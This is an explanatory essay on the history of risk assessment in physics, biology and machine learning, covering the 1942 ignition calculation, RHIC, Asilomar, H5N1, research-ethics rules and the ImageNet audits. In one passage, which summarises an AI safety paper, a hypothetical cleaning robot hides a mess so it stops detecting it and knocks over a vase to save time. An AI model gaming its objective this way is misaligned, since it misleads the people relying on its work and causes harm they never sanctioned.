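# How machine learning research came to assess its own risks

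## What risk assessment is and how other sciences came to do it

Risk assessment means working out, before acting, what harm an action could do, how likely and how serious that harm is, and whether it is small enough to accept. Engineers who build aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants do it routinely. Machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, had no regular procedure for it until the 2020s, although people had by then used its products for years to filter mail, translate text and recognise faces. The researchers who began to develop one borrowed most of it from older fields.

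### The steps of an assessment

A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as a flammable gas, a faulty valve or, in machine learning, a dataset or something a program can do. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A tank of petrol is the same hazard in a desert as beside a school, but the risk is greater beside the school because a fire there could hurt more people.

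*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sets out the steps that most international standards share. Assessors first set the scope and decide how much risk they would accept. They then identify the hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm, and compare the result with the criteria they chose at the start. If the risk is too high, they reduce it and compare again. Someone then decides how to proceed, and the assessors keep a record throughout.

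Suppose a university laboratory wants to run a pressurised steel vessel 200 times a year. The staff list what could go wrong and decide that the only hazard that matters is a burst. From the maker's records they put the chance of a burst at 1 in 10,000 per run, or about 2 in 100 per year, and they expect a burst to injure both people who work in the room. Likelihood times severity gives 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 serious injuries a year. This is forty times the university's limit, set before the calculation, of 0.001, or one injury in a thousand years of running. A steel screen that would prevent 95 per cent of the injuries lowers the figure to 0.002, still twice the limit. Adding a relief valve that makes bursts ten times rarer lowers it to 0.0002. The safety officer, who has the power to refuse, approves the plan with both measures and files the figures, the assumptions and the date.

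The arithmetic is easy, but its inputs may be wrong or incomplete. The maker's records may describe a different kind of vessel, and the staff may never have thought of a gas leak. Engineers have developed methods for catching such omissions. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) dates safety engineering to around the Second World War, when military operators saw that many of their losses came from avoidable design flaws. In one common method, failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists every function of a system and every way each could fail. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, multiplies the three scores, and deals with the highest products first. Engineers have used the method on the space shuttle and on nuclear plants. The product only ranks the failures, so the team needs a separate limit to decide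 when to stop.

Five features separate a formal assessment from an informed opinion:

1. The assessors name the hazards.
2. They state their method, which may be a calculation, a test or a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting).
3. They set the threshold beforehand, whether as a probability or, as AI companies now often do, as a level of capability.
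4. Someone has the power to say no.
5. A written record survives, so that others can check the work.

### Physics: calculating the chance of catastrophe

Physicists made one of the best-known early assessments in secret. In the summer of 1942, a group under Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller was studying whether an atomic explosion could set off a larger one by making light nuclei fuse. Teller noticed that the heat might also fuse nuclei in the surrounding air or water, in a self-sustaining reaction that might spread around the world. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that risk. The group recalculated at once. The reaction could spread through the air only if fusion released energy faster than the hot air radiated it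 away, and the physicists concluded that fusion could not do so.

Compton may even have set a limit on the risk he would accept. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* cites a 1959 feature in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported him saying that he would not go ahead if the chance of vaporising the earth was above about three in a million. Buck's feature appeared fourteen years after the first bomb test, so it is much weaker evidence of a limit than a record written before the test would be.

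The assessment took place inside a state weapons project, where wartime secrecy ruled out outside review. The physicists also had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer. Ord suggests that a second team working separately, or a "red team" ordered to argue against the bomb, could have partly made up for these problems. He doubts that the calculation deserved full confidence, and points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954. Scientists at Los Alamos expected a yield of 5 megatons and got three times as much, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing.

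Milder secrecy persisted after the war. In the 1970s some physicists speculated that collisions of heavy nuclei at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory might create abnormal matter that would swallow ordinary matter. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) describes how a committee met behind closed doors in response and produced a one-page report dated 14 May 1979. That was about five years after the first experiments with light nuclei and two years before the laboratory began to accelerate uranium. When Kapusta later asked the director's office for a copy, it had no record of one.

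Brookhaven National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, assessed the risks of a new collider after people outside the laboratory raised concerns. In 1999 it was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) describes how readers of a *Scientific American* article wrote to the magazine, afraid that the machine would create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but he mentioned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert whatever they touched into strange matter. Journalists began to call, and Brookhaven's director then appointed a panel of four physicists, including Wilczek. Another member, Robert Jaffe, called the safety question absurd but explained that ignoring it would have hurt the laboratory's reputation.

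The panel of Jaffe, Busza and colleagues examined three hazards in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*: a black hole, a strangelet, and a collapse of empty space into a more stable state. To estimate the chance of a collapse, the panel compared RHIC's collisions with those caused by cosmic rays. Cosmic rays have caused about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and RHIC would cause about 2 × 10¹¹. Since none of the natural collisions had destroyed anything, the panel put the chance over the machine's lifetime at no more than about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Strangelets were harder to assess. The panel argued that a strangelet would be dangerous only if four unlikely conditions all held, and that the Moon had survived some 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei. It saw no reason to delay the collider.

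It also declined to set a threshold for acceptable probability or to weigh probability against severity. The review did name hazards, state its method and leave a public record, but the person who could refuse to let the work start ran the laboratory that wanted to start it.

The missing threshold soon caused trouble. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, by the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, examined what the lunar evidence implied numerically. According to Johnson, one of the panel's models showed only that the chance of disaster was at most 1 in 10,000, which the panel had called a comfortable margin of error. With six billion people then alive, a 1 in 10,000 risk would mean 600,000 expected deaths, whereas US regulators may act on a one-in-a-million chance of a single death. The panel revised the limit to 1 in 100,000 and replied that its case for safety had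 never depended on the Moon, since basic physics already ruled out a dangerous strangelet.

That reply is only as good as the physics and the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the difficulty into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

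A safety report gives only the chance of catastrophe if its argument holds. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The total chance is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Doubt about the argument can raise an estimate of one in a billion far more than it can lower it, because the estimate is already close to zero. Ord and colleagues favour adding a second, independent argument, because it is less likely that both are flawed than that either one is.

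### Biology: containment and publication

Biologists had no such calculation. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA, but according to *Trust in Science* they could not predict how the new combinations would behave. They worried most about genes for antibiotic resistance, bacterial toxins, and sequences from viruses that cause cancer. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg lectured on joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Afterwards, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, about eighty people discussed the hazards of genetic engineering over beer until midnight.

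In July 1974 Berg and colleagues published a letter in three journals that asked scientists everywhere to stop two types of experiment until scientists could meet to discuss the risks. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how three working groups prepared for the meeting by assessing the hazards of plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA), animal viruses and the DNA of more complex cells. The meeting took place at Asilomar, California, on 24–27 February 1975. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the participants agreed that scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment and that the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They sorted experiments into classes and gave each class a level of containment, which let them set a standard without assigning probabilities to the risks.

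No government called the meeting, and *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts this with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that took effect a month later. The moratorium was not legally binding. Most of the scientists who judged the hazards wanted to do the experiments themselves, though lawyers, physicians and journalists also attended.

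Asilomar dealt mainly with accidents, but a dispute that broke out in 2011 concerned dual use, meaning research that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Two teams with US government funding had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between them. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The journals' editors saw that the results might help someone make a weapon and, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details others would need to repeat the work.

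The board, which could only advise, reversed its position in March 2012 after seeing revised papers. It backed full publication of one unanimously and of the other by 12 votes to 6 (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). By then the experiments were long finished, and the remaining decision was whether to publish the results. The government concluded that review had to come before funding. From 2013 its health department required certain H5N1 proposals to meet seven criteria, including that no safer method could answer the same question, and reviewers above the funding agency could block the money.

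Reviewers can veto only the proposals that reach them. Under a broader version of the rules, which the department adopted in 2017, reviewers had seen four proposals by 2024. They approved two with changes, let one go ahead without its riskiest part, and turned one down. Yet in a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said that their institutions did research that might fall under the definition. Either many of them misread the definition or most of the research escaped review. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording of the latest policy will cause confusion.

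### How machine learning research works

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the process of setting them. A very simple model might have a single weight, w, and multiply its input by w. Suppose training starts at w = 1, and the data include an input of 2 with a correct output of 6. The model outputs 2, which is 4 too low. The training program squares that difference to get an error of 16, works out whether raising or lowering w would shrink the error, and moves w a small step in that direction, say to 1.8. The output is now 3.6. After many steps, w settles near 3. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has billions of weights and learns to predict the next fragment of a text, but its training follows the same principle.

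Researchers find out what such a model can do by testing it after training, because nobody programs its abilities by hand. Users sometimes discover abilities that the researchers missed. The designers of a collider, by contrast, know the energy of its collisions before they switch it on.

Researchers compare methods using benchmarks, which are shared datasets with an agreed score. One team trains a model on part of the data and reports its score on examples the model has not seen, and the next team tries to beat that score. Rismani and colleagues argue that evaluation in the field has centred on a narrow set of such scores, and that researchers have treated accuracy as the goal when it is at best a stand-in for some of the risks. An average score can hide errors concentrated in one group. A model that mislabels 20 of 1,000 photographs is 98 per cent accurate, but if all 20 mistakes are among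 the 100 photographs of one group, it mislabels one in five of that group's photographs.

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is among the largest. Authors submit a finished paper, and a few volunteers from the same field judge whether it is sound, new and significant. More senior researchers then accept or reject it. Many authors put the paper online before the review begins. When a reviewer sees a danger, the experiment is therefore already over, as it was for the biosecurity board in 2011, and the paper is often already public.

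Researchers often release more than the paper. They may publish the code, which lets others repeat the training if they have the data and the computers, or the dataset, which others can use for their own purposes. They may also publish the model's weights. Training a large model can cost many millions of dollars, but anyone who has the weights can run the model for far less, and can train it further to change its behaviour or remove its safeguards. Once other people have copied the weights, the developer cannot get them back. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own machines and let people send requests over the internet, which allows it to watch for misuse and cut users off.

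## Why machine learning papers before 2020 seldom discussed risk

Some machine learning researchers may have thought about harm before they published, but they almost never discussed it in their papers until 2020, when NeurIPS began to require a statement of broader impact. There are at least five competing explanations for this, and each implies a different time when researchers should have started discussing harm.

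### How rare the discussion was

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied 100 of the most cited papers, by Semantic Scholar's counts, from NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another leading conference. They chose papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 to distinguish lasting habits from brief trends. A team of six read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and marked every quality presented as desirable, annotating more than 3,500 sentences. They also graded each paper on its treatment of possible harm, and one sentence on the subject was enough to avoid the lowest grade.

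Ninety-eight of the 100 papers did not mention possible harm, one mentioned it briefly and one discussed it. Performance was presented as a merit in 96 papers, the ability to generalise to new data in 89, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. The 98 included work on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesising video, although other researchers had already studied the misuse of such techniques.

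Birhane and colleagues chose influential papers because such papers reflect and shape what a field values. The 98 per cent figure therefore describes those 100 papers and does not necessarily hold for the whole field. Less famous authors may have been more cautious, the sample omits the years from 2010 to 2017, and the readers would have missed a warning in the middle of a paper. Pairs of readers graded 40 per cent of the papers and agreed well on the treatment of harm, though less well on which values a paper expressed. Conference papers are also short, so an author may have considered harm but left it out because reviewers would prefer another experiment. The count is better evidence of what the field rewarded than of what its members were thinking about.

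Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended the work to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, using programs that look for telltale words. Birhane and colleagues had also tried keyword searches and found that they missed values expressed indirectly. Abstracts in computer vision, the study of images, stressed performance, generalisability and novelty, much as the smaller study had found. But Jiang and colleagues did not count mentions of harm, and abstracts are unlikely to contain caveats, so the larger study does not test the finding about harm.

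Research on language processing shows a similar gap. Hovy and Spruit (2016), in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, searched the field's main archive of papers for words beginning with "ethic" and got three results. One was a panel discussion, one was a book review, and the third dealt mostly with the legal status and quality of datasets. The organisers of NAACL, a conference in the field, listed a handful of workshops from 2014 onwards as the start of wider attention to ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, has had a code of ethics since 1973.

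One exception was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two Californian universities. It set out five ways in which a learning system might cause accidents, using the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, or cover up a mess so that it no longer detects one. While trying out new ways to clean, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket. It might carry habits from one workplace into another where they are dangerous, or make more decisions than a person has time to check. The paper proposed experiments on each problem, but it did not estimate how likely the accidents were or set a limit on acceptable risk. It presented accidents as technical problems that ordinary machine learning research could solve, which probably helped it find readers in a field that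 rewarded technical results.

### Systems too weak to do harm

For much of its history, the field mostly produced programs that worked only in demonstrations and were unlikely to hurt anyone. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace AI research from 1956 to 2021 through 45 interviews, archives and an analysis of 90,000 papers. They describe how slow computers confined early researchers to "toy problems", such as puzzles with discs and pegs, or simulated worlds in which a robot stacked blocks.

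Programs that solved small problems seldom solved larger ones, because the number of possibilities grew too fast. A program with ten options at each step must consider 1,000 sequences to look three steps ahead, and ten billion to look ten steps ahead. The expert systems of the 1980s, which drew conclusions from rules written by specialists, failed in a different way. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive organs, because it had no rule excluding such diseases in men. Researchers had also promised so much that a warning about dangerous machines might have sounded like another exaggerated claim. Even in 2016, Hovy and Spruit complained that people outside the field either dismissed AI or exaggerated its dangers.

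The explanation fits 1970 much better than 2018. Even some early systems had consequences. Koch and Peterson mention expert systems that worked out which loans a bank customer could have, and a missile-targeting system that DARPA, the US military's research agency, counted as a success. By 2018 researchers were publishing methods for swapping faces in video. Yet only two of the 100 papers that Birhane and colleagues read mentioned harm at all, so at most two of those from 2018 and 2019 did.

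The turning point for modern systems came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image recognition competition by a wide margin. A field might well need more than seven years after such an advance to change how it writes papers, but then something other than weak systems has to explain the delay.

### Competition for the best score

One possible reason is the way the field measured progress. Koch and Peterson trace it to DARPA's disappointment with AI in the 1980s. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager there, proposed a competition in which the agency would choose a task and award the grant to the team whose program was most accurate on unseen data. Every team had to share its methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical speech recogniser from the company BBN Technologies narrowly beat one from Carnegie Mellon University that used hand-written rules. The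 agency invited five more teams the following year, and the statistical approach won clearly.

This settled arguments that had divided researchers for decades, and the practice spread to text and images. It also narrowed what researchers reported. Many earlier papers had included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed how much data a method needed. Tables of accuracy alone largely replaced these graphs. A record score became almost a requirement for acceptance at the main conferences.

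An author with a month left before a deadline can spend it raising her system's score by half a point or finding out whom the system might hurt. The higher score may get the paper accepted. Studying harm won't raise the score, and a bad result gives reviewers a reason to object. She also knows that a rival may put the same idea online next week. Even if she cares about harm, she may choose to work on the score, because if she studies harm instead, the paper that people read and cite will probably be someone else's.

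The idea that benchmarks kept authors from discussing risk is an inference from Koch and Peterson's history, which mainly explains why one family of methods crowded out the others. They list invasions of privacy, energy use and social bias among the drawbacks of that dominance, but they did not test this idea. Birhane and colleagues found that papers reused the same datasets for years and rarely criticised earlier work for its data or goals, which is consistent with it.

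Competition alone cannot explain why these papers seldom discussed risk, however. The virologists who altered bird flu also wanted to publish first, yet their field reviewed hazards. Competition for scores could also favour safety if someone found a way to measure a harm, since researchers would then compete to reduce it.

### Harm as the user's responsibility

Many researchers thought that harm arose when other people applied their work. Birhane and colleagues note that hardly anyone argues in print that machine learning is neutral, but related claims are common: that long-term effects are too hard to predict, that social effects lie outside a computer scientist's expertise, and that critics should direct complaints at whoever used the system with bad data.

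A serious argument for leaving out risk is that the inventor of a method does not know who will use it, on whom, or with what safeguards, and without that knowledge nobody can estimate how likely or how severe a harm would be. A method for classifying images, for example, can sort tumours or pick out demonstrators. A hospital that buys the system is in a position to make that estimate. Hovy and Spruit give examples from language research. Analysis of writing style can reveal who wrote a historical text, but it can also expose an anonymous dissident. Techniques that detect fake reviews can also generate them. Hovy and Spruit concluded that a single researcher could hardly solve such dual-use problems and that the community would have to act together.

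The argument that a method's uses can't be foreseen is less convincing when authors predict benefits, such as helping doctors, but not harms. Most of the 100 papers that Birhane and colleagues sampled mentioned no social need, but 32 did. Only four of those rigorously justified the connection, and only two of the 100 papers mentioned a harm.

Some harms also begin before anyone applies the work. Hovy and Spruit cite studies in which leading language models were markedly less accurate on text by young people and ethnic minorities, because the models had learned from writing by other groups. A company that adopts such a model may have no way to detect this fault. Whoever chose the training data is best placed to find it.

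The division of labour also assumes that someone later in the process assesses the risks. But if a researcher leaves this to the company and the company trusts the published paper, both can act reasonably without either one assessing the risks.

### Research rules that exempted public data

After the Nuremberg trials exposed the experiments of Nazi doctors, medical researchers adopted rules to protect the people they studied. Universities now have ethics boards, called institutional review boards in the United States, that must approve such work in advance. Hovy and Spruit thought the most likely reason language researchers had said little about risk was that their work had not directly involved human subjects. Researchers worked on newspaper articles and novels, often old ones, and nothing they did to the text could affect its author, so a board would have had no reason to object. Hovy and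 Spruit argued that this changed when researchers turned to social media, whose authors are alive and identifiable.

The US rules did not change with it. The Department of Health and Human Services publishes them as *Protection of Human Subjects*, and they cover research that the federal government conducts, funds or regulates. Under the 2005 text, a human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains either data through intervention or interaction, or identifiable private information. Research on existing data is exempt if the data are publicly available, or if the researcher records them in a way that does not identify anyone.

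Suppose a university team downloads a million public photographs of living people from the web and trains a program to recognise faces. The project is likely to be exempt from review because the pictures are already public and the team never interacts with the people in them. A board that reviewed it anyway would consider what the research might do to those people, but not what a police force might later do with the program, because the rules say boards "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

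SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting people in research, explains and defends this limit in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). It argues that boards should consider direct harm to bystanders and communities, but that remote effects are too speculative for them to consider. In its example of a study of aggression in the brothers of young offenders, a board should consider whether the findings would stigmatise the families, but not whether politicians might respond by putting the families under surveillance.

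The committee acknowledged that research on data without names can still harm groups of people and that the rules do not cover such research. It left the problem to sponsors, institutions, researchers and journal editors. Biology has other bodies for such questions, including biosafety committees, which consider danger to the public and the environment. Machine learning had no equivalent of these bodies or of the board that advised on the bird flu papers.

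*Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature* (Santy, Rani and Choudhury, 2021) found that fewer than 0.8 per cent of natural language processing papers since 2006 had sought approval from the existing boards. The share rose to just under 1.3 per cent after 2016. The kinds of work approved closely matched the rules. Of 58 conference and journal papers that the team checked by hand, 24 had approval for collecting data and 20 for having people label it, but only one had approval for putting an existing dataset to a new use and one for a whole system.

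In 2019 and 2020, about 35 per cent of papers at CHI, a conference on how people use computers, mentioned a review board or a consent form, compared with fewer than 2.5 per cent at CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision. Most CHI papers include a study of users, which boards must review.

This kind of approval protects the people in a study but does not assess what the finished technology might do, so even CHI's 35 per cent is weak evidence that researchers considered wider risks. The lack of a rule also doesn't explain why nobody assessed those risks voluntarily. The biologists at Asilomar had no legal duty to meet, and Brookhaven's director appointed his panel because of public alarm. Machine learning researchers could also have acted without a rule at any time.

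### Commercial incentives

By the late 2010s many machine learning researchers worked for companies that had reasons not to discuss risk. In a sample of papers studied by Birhane and colleagues, the share with an author at a company rose from 24 per cent in 2008–09 to 55 per cent in 2018–19, and the share with an author at one of the largest technology firms rose from 13 to 47 per cent. With funding included, 79 per cent of the later papers had corporate ties. Koch and Peterson report that in 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Companies and elite universities also produced most of the benchmarks that other researchers used, which gave them much influence over what counted as progress.

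A company profits from a new capability as soon as it can sell it, while much of the harm may fall on people who are not its customers. Assessing risks takes staff time and can delay a product, and a written list of hazards may later become evidence in a lawsuit. Birhane and colleagues argue that under such conditions companies may see safety and informed consent as slow and expensive. They describe the growth of corporate influence as consistent with the values they found in the papers, but do not claim that one caused the other.

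Commercial pressure may have prolonged the habit of leaving out risk, but the habit began before companies were heavily involved in the research. In 2008–09 about three quarters of the papers had no author at a company, and more than half had no corporate ties at all. With at most two exceptions, these papers left out risk just as the rest did. Companies also have reasons to look for risks, since a scandal can drive customers away.

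Santy and colleagues found that one of 841 language papers from industry mentioned a review board or consent form, against 52 of 7,730 from universities. The difference may not reflect corporate neglect. They point out that companies may run fewer user studies, or may collect their data in a separate operation that the paper does not describe. One paper is also too few to support a firm conclusion.

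### Why support for review did not produce it

Many researchers said they wanted more scrutiny. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The survey ran in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the full version of its text generator GPT-2. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted, 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of it. Fifty-nine per cent agreed that research institutions should review the ethical implications of work before publishing it, 20 per cent strongly and 39 per cent somewhat.

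In the same survey, 68 per cent wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, compared with 47 per cent in a similar survey in 2016. But the two surveys defined safety differently. The 2016 definition covered research whose main aim was to reduce risk instead of improving capabilities, and its examples included threats to human existence. The later definition covered making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. That is easier to support, so the new wording may account for some or all of the increase.

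Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, and their work had less influence by the usual citation measure. Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying sign of bias, but they could compare the two groups only on traits such as workplace and citations, not on opinions. If all 524 respondents answered the question about review, it had about 309 known supporters, or a tenth of the people contacted. The survey shows that support was common among those who replied, but it is weaker evidence that most of the field agreed.

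Even a real majority in favour of review might not have changed anything. Suppose two rival laboratories are each deciding whether to review their papers before release. A laboratory that does a review loses 2 units through delay, but each review gives both laboratories 1.5 units of public trust. If both review, each gains 3 − 2 = 1. If only one does, it ends up with 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and its rival gets 1.5. If neither does, both get 0. Each laboratory does better by skipping the review, whatever the other decides, even though both would say in a survey that they favour review and would prefer a rule that bound them both.

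The respondents' views on sharing also left reviewers little room. When asked which parts of a project researchers must share every time, 84 per cent included a general description of the methods, but only 22 per cent included the trained model. Someone who supports review but thinks methods must always be published could let a reviewer withhold the model but not the method. The survey question about review did not mention a threshold for withholding work or anyone with the power to refuse publication. It described a norm of serious discussion, which people can support without agreeing on what should happen when the discussion raises concerns.

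Opinion did have an effect when it could be directed at a particular organisation. In 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US Department of Defense, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The employees had to persuade only one employer to give up one contract. A researcher who wanted every paper reviewed for harm would have had to persuade hundreds of universities and companies, or else the conference organisers, who could already reject papers.

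### What each explanation leads one to expect

The explanations can all be partly true, but they point to different times and places for the first assessments.

| Explanation | When assessment should appear | Where it should appear first | Evidence against the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak systems | Soon after models become able to cause serious harm | With the most capable models, whoever builds them | Long silence about systems that are already doing harm |
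| Competition for scores | When reviewers ask for it, or when someone turns a harm into a benchmark | At conferences that change their criteria, and for harms that are easy to measure | Teams that give up a publication or a lead to study a hazard, without being asked |
| Division of labour | When the people who build a model also put it to use | At developers that offer their own models to the public | Careful assessment of a method or dataset with no application in view |
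| Institutions | When a funder, a conference or a state requires it | Within the scope of the rule, and no further | Thorough assessment that nobody required, or a rule that changes nothing |
| Commercial incentives | When neglect becomes more expensive than assessment, through scandal, lawsuits or fines | At universities and non-profit bodies before companies | Companies that delay a profitable product without outside pressure |

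When a large company assesses a powerful new model before selling it, three of the explanations fit equally well, because the model is capable, the company both builds and supplies it, and a scandal would be expensive. A better test is a small team that has no product to sell and finds that its model is dangerous. Another is a new requirement that takes effect in a year when the technology has barely changed, because more capable systems are then unlikely to explain a sudden increase in assessment.

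## ImageNet and face analysis: harms found after release

AlexNet won its competition in 2012 on photographs from ImageNet, a dataset that a group at Princeton University had introduced in 2009. Laboratories around the world trained and compared their programs on it. Meanwhile, companies began to sell programs that guess a person's sex from a picture of their face. Most of the research on how ImageNet and these commercial programs treated the people in the pictures came after their release.

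### How the makers of ImageNet checked it

ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms. They entered the words in each set into several image search engines, and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian for variety (Deng, Dong and colleagues, *ImageNet*, 2009). Only about one result in ten showed the right thing, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to say whether each picture contained the object.

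Workers often disagreed, so the group calculated how much agreement each category needed. At least ten workers voted on a sample of pictures from each category, and the group used those votes to estimate how reliable later votes would be. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97 per cent chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83 per cent chance that it showed a Burmese cat. Workers kept voting on a picture until it reached a preset confidence level. Other people then checked 80 categories and found that 99.7 per cent of the labels were right. The procedure had a test, a threshold and an independent check, much like a formal risk assessment, but it covered only wrong labels.

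The 2009 version of ImageNet held 3.2 million pictures of things such as mammals, furniture and fruit, and had no categories for people. The full dataset grew to 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories, 2,832 of which described people. The makers foresaw that some categories could be offensive. According to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), the makers removed every category whose WordNet definition contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but some offensive terms had no such warning and stayed in.

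*The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) points out that ImageNet's makers never obtained consent from the people in the photographs. The pictures were already public, so the US rules on human subjects research would probably have exempted the project from review.

### What the audits of 2019 to 2021 found

In September 2018 a team that included two of ImageNet's original makers began to examine its categories for people. The following January the team stopped downloads of the full dataset. The 1,000-category subset used in the competition, whose only categories for people are scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player, remained available. Twelve graduate students then went through the 2,832 labels for people and flagged 1,593 as unsafe. Some were slurs, and others, such as religions and sexual orientations, could offend when applied to a stranger.

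Many of the other 1,239 labels described things that a photograph cannot show, such as whether someone is a philanthropist. For "Bahamian", the search engines had returned mostly people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. The team asked paid workers to rate from 1 to 5 how easily each label brought an image to mind, and only 158 labels scored 4 or more. The team chose that cut-off after looking at the results. The scale was also imperfect, since "daughter" scored 5 although nobody can tell from a picture whose daughter a woman is.

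Most people who heard about these labels did so through an art project. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen described a child in sunglasses whom ImageNet listed under "failure, loser" and a young man with a beer listed under "alcoholic". They also trained a program on only the people categories and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where visitors could upload a photograph and see how the program labelled them. Euronews' *Everyday people* (2019) reports that the project drew wide attention on a Monday in September 2019, during an exhibition in Milan. The ImageNet team published its findings the next day. It had been working on them for a year and submitted its paper in August, so the outcry did not prompt the audit, though it may have hastened the announcement.

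In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) examined the competition subset, which the team had left online. Using face-analysis software, they counted between 101,070 and 132,201 people in it. They then searched the swimwear and underwear categories by hand and confirmed 62 pictures as misogynistic, including photographs taken up women's skirts and voyeuristic shots from beaches. They could easily identify some of the women, including teachers and doctors, with a commercial search engine that looks for matching faces online, and a blackmailer could have done the same. Prabhu and Birhane argue that the makers could have kept such pictures out by telling the Mechanical Turk workers to reject them.

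They also found racial slurs among the labels of Tiny Images, a set of 79 million small pictures that also took its categories from WordNet. Its curators withdrew the whole dataset after the press covered the findings.

The ImageNet team next examined the faces in the competition subset. For *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) ran a face detector over the subset and paid workers to correct the results. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 pictures, or 17 per cent of the pictures. They then trained a range of standard programs on blurred and unblurred versions. Blurring reduced accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points on the more lenient of two measures, which allows five guesses per picture. Fear of losing accuracy was therefore little reason to leave faces visible. Blurring gives only partial protection, because people can sometimes recognise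 a person by height or clothing.

The ImageNet team announced in March 2021 that the full dataset no longer contained the categories judged unsafe or impossible to picture. Luccioni and Crawford reported that the new version had 2,674 fewer categories and about a million fewer pictures. Yet 25,593 pictures from the removed categories remained under other labels, because ImageNet had often put the same picture in several categories. Some pictures from "cover girl" now appeared under "G-string". The team told VentureBeat (*ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact*) that it planned to replace the competition pictures with versions in which faces were blurred, but the website still offered both in 2024.

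The clean-up had little effect on which version of the data people used. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 models in a popular software library, all trained on some version of the full dataset. Of the 20 that came after the clean-up, only one used the cleaned version. Most of the 65 used either the 2011 version, which the official site no longer offers, or a variant made inside Google or Microsoft. The makers of a dataset cannot recall copies that others already have, just as developers cannot recall a model's weights once they are public.

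### The Gender Shades audit

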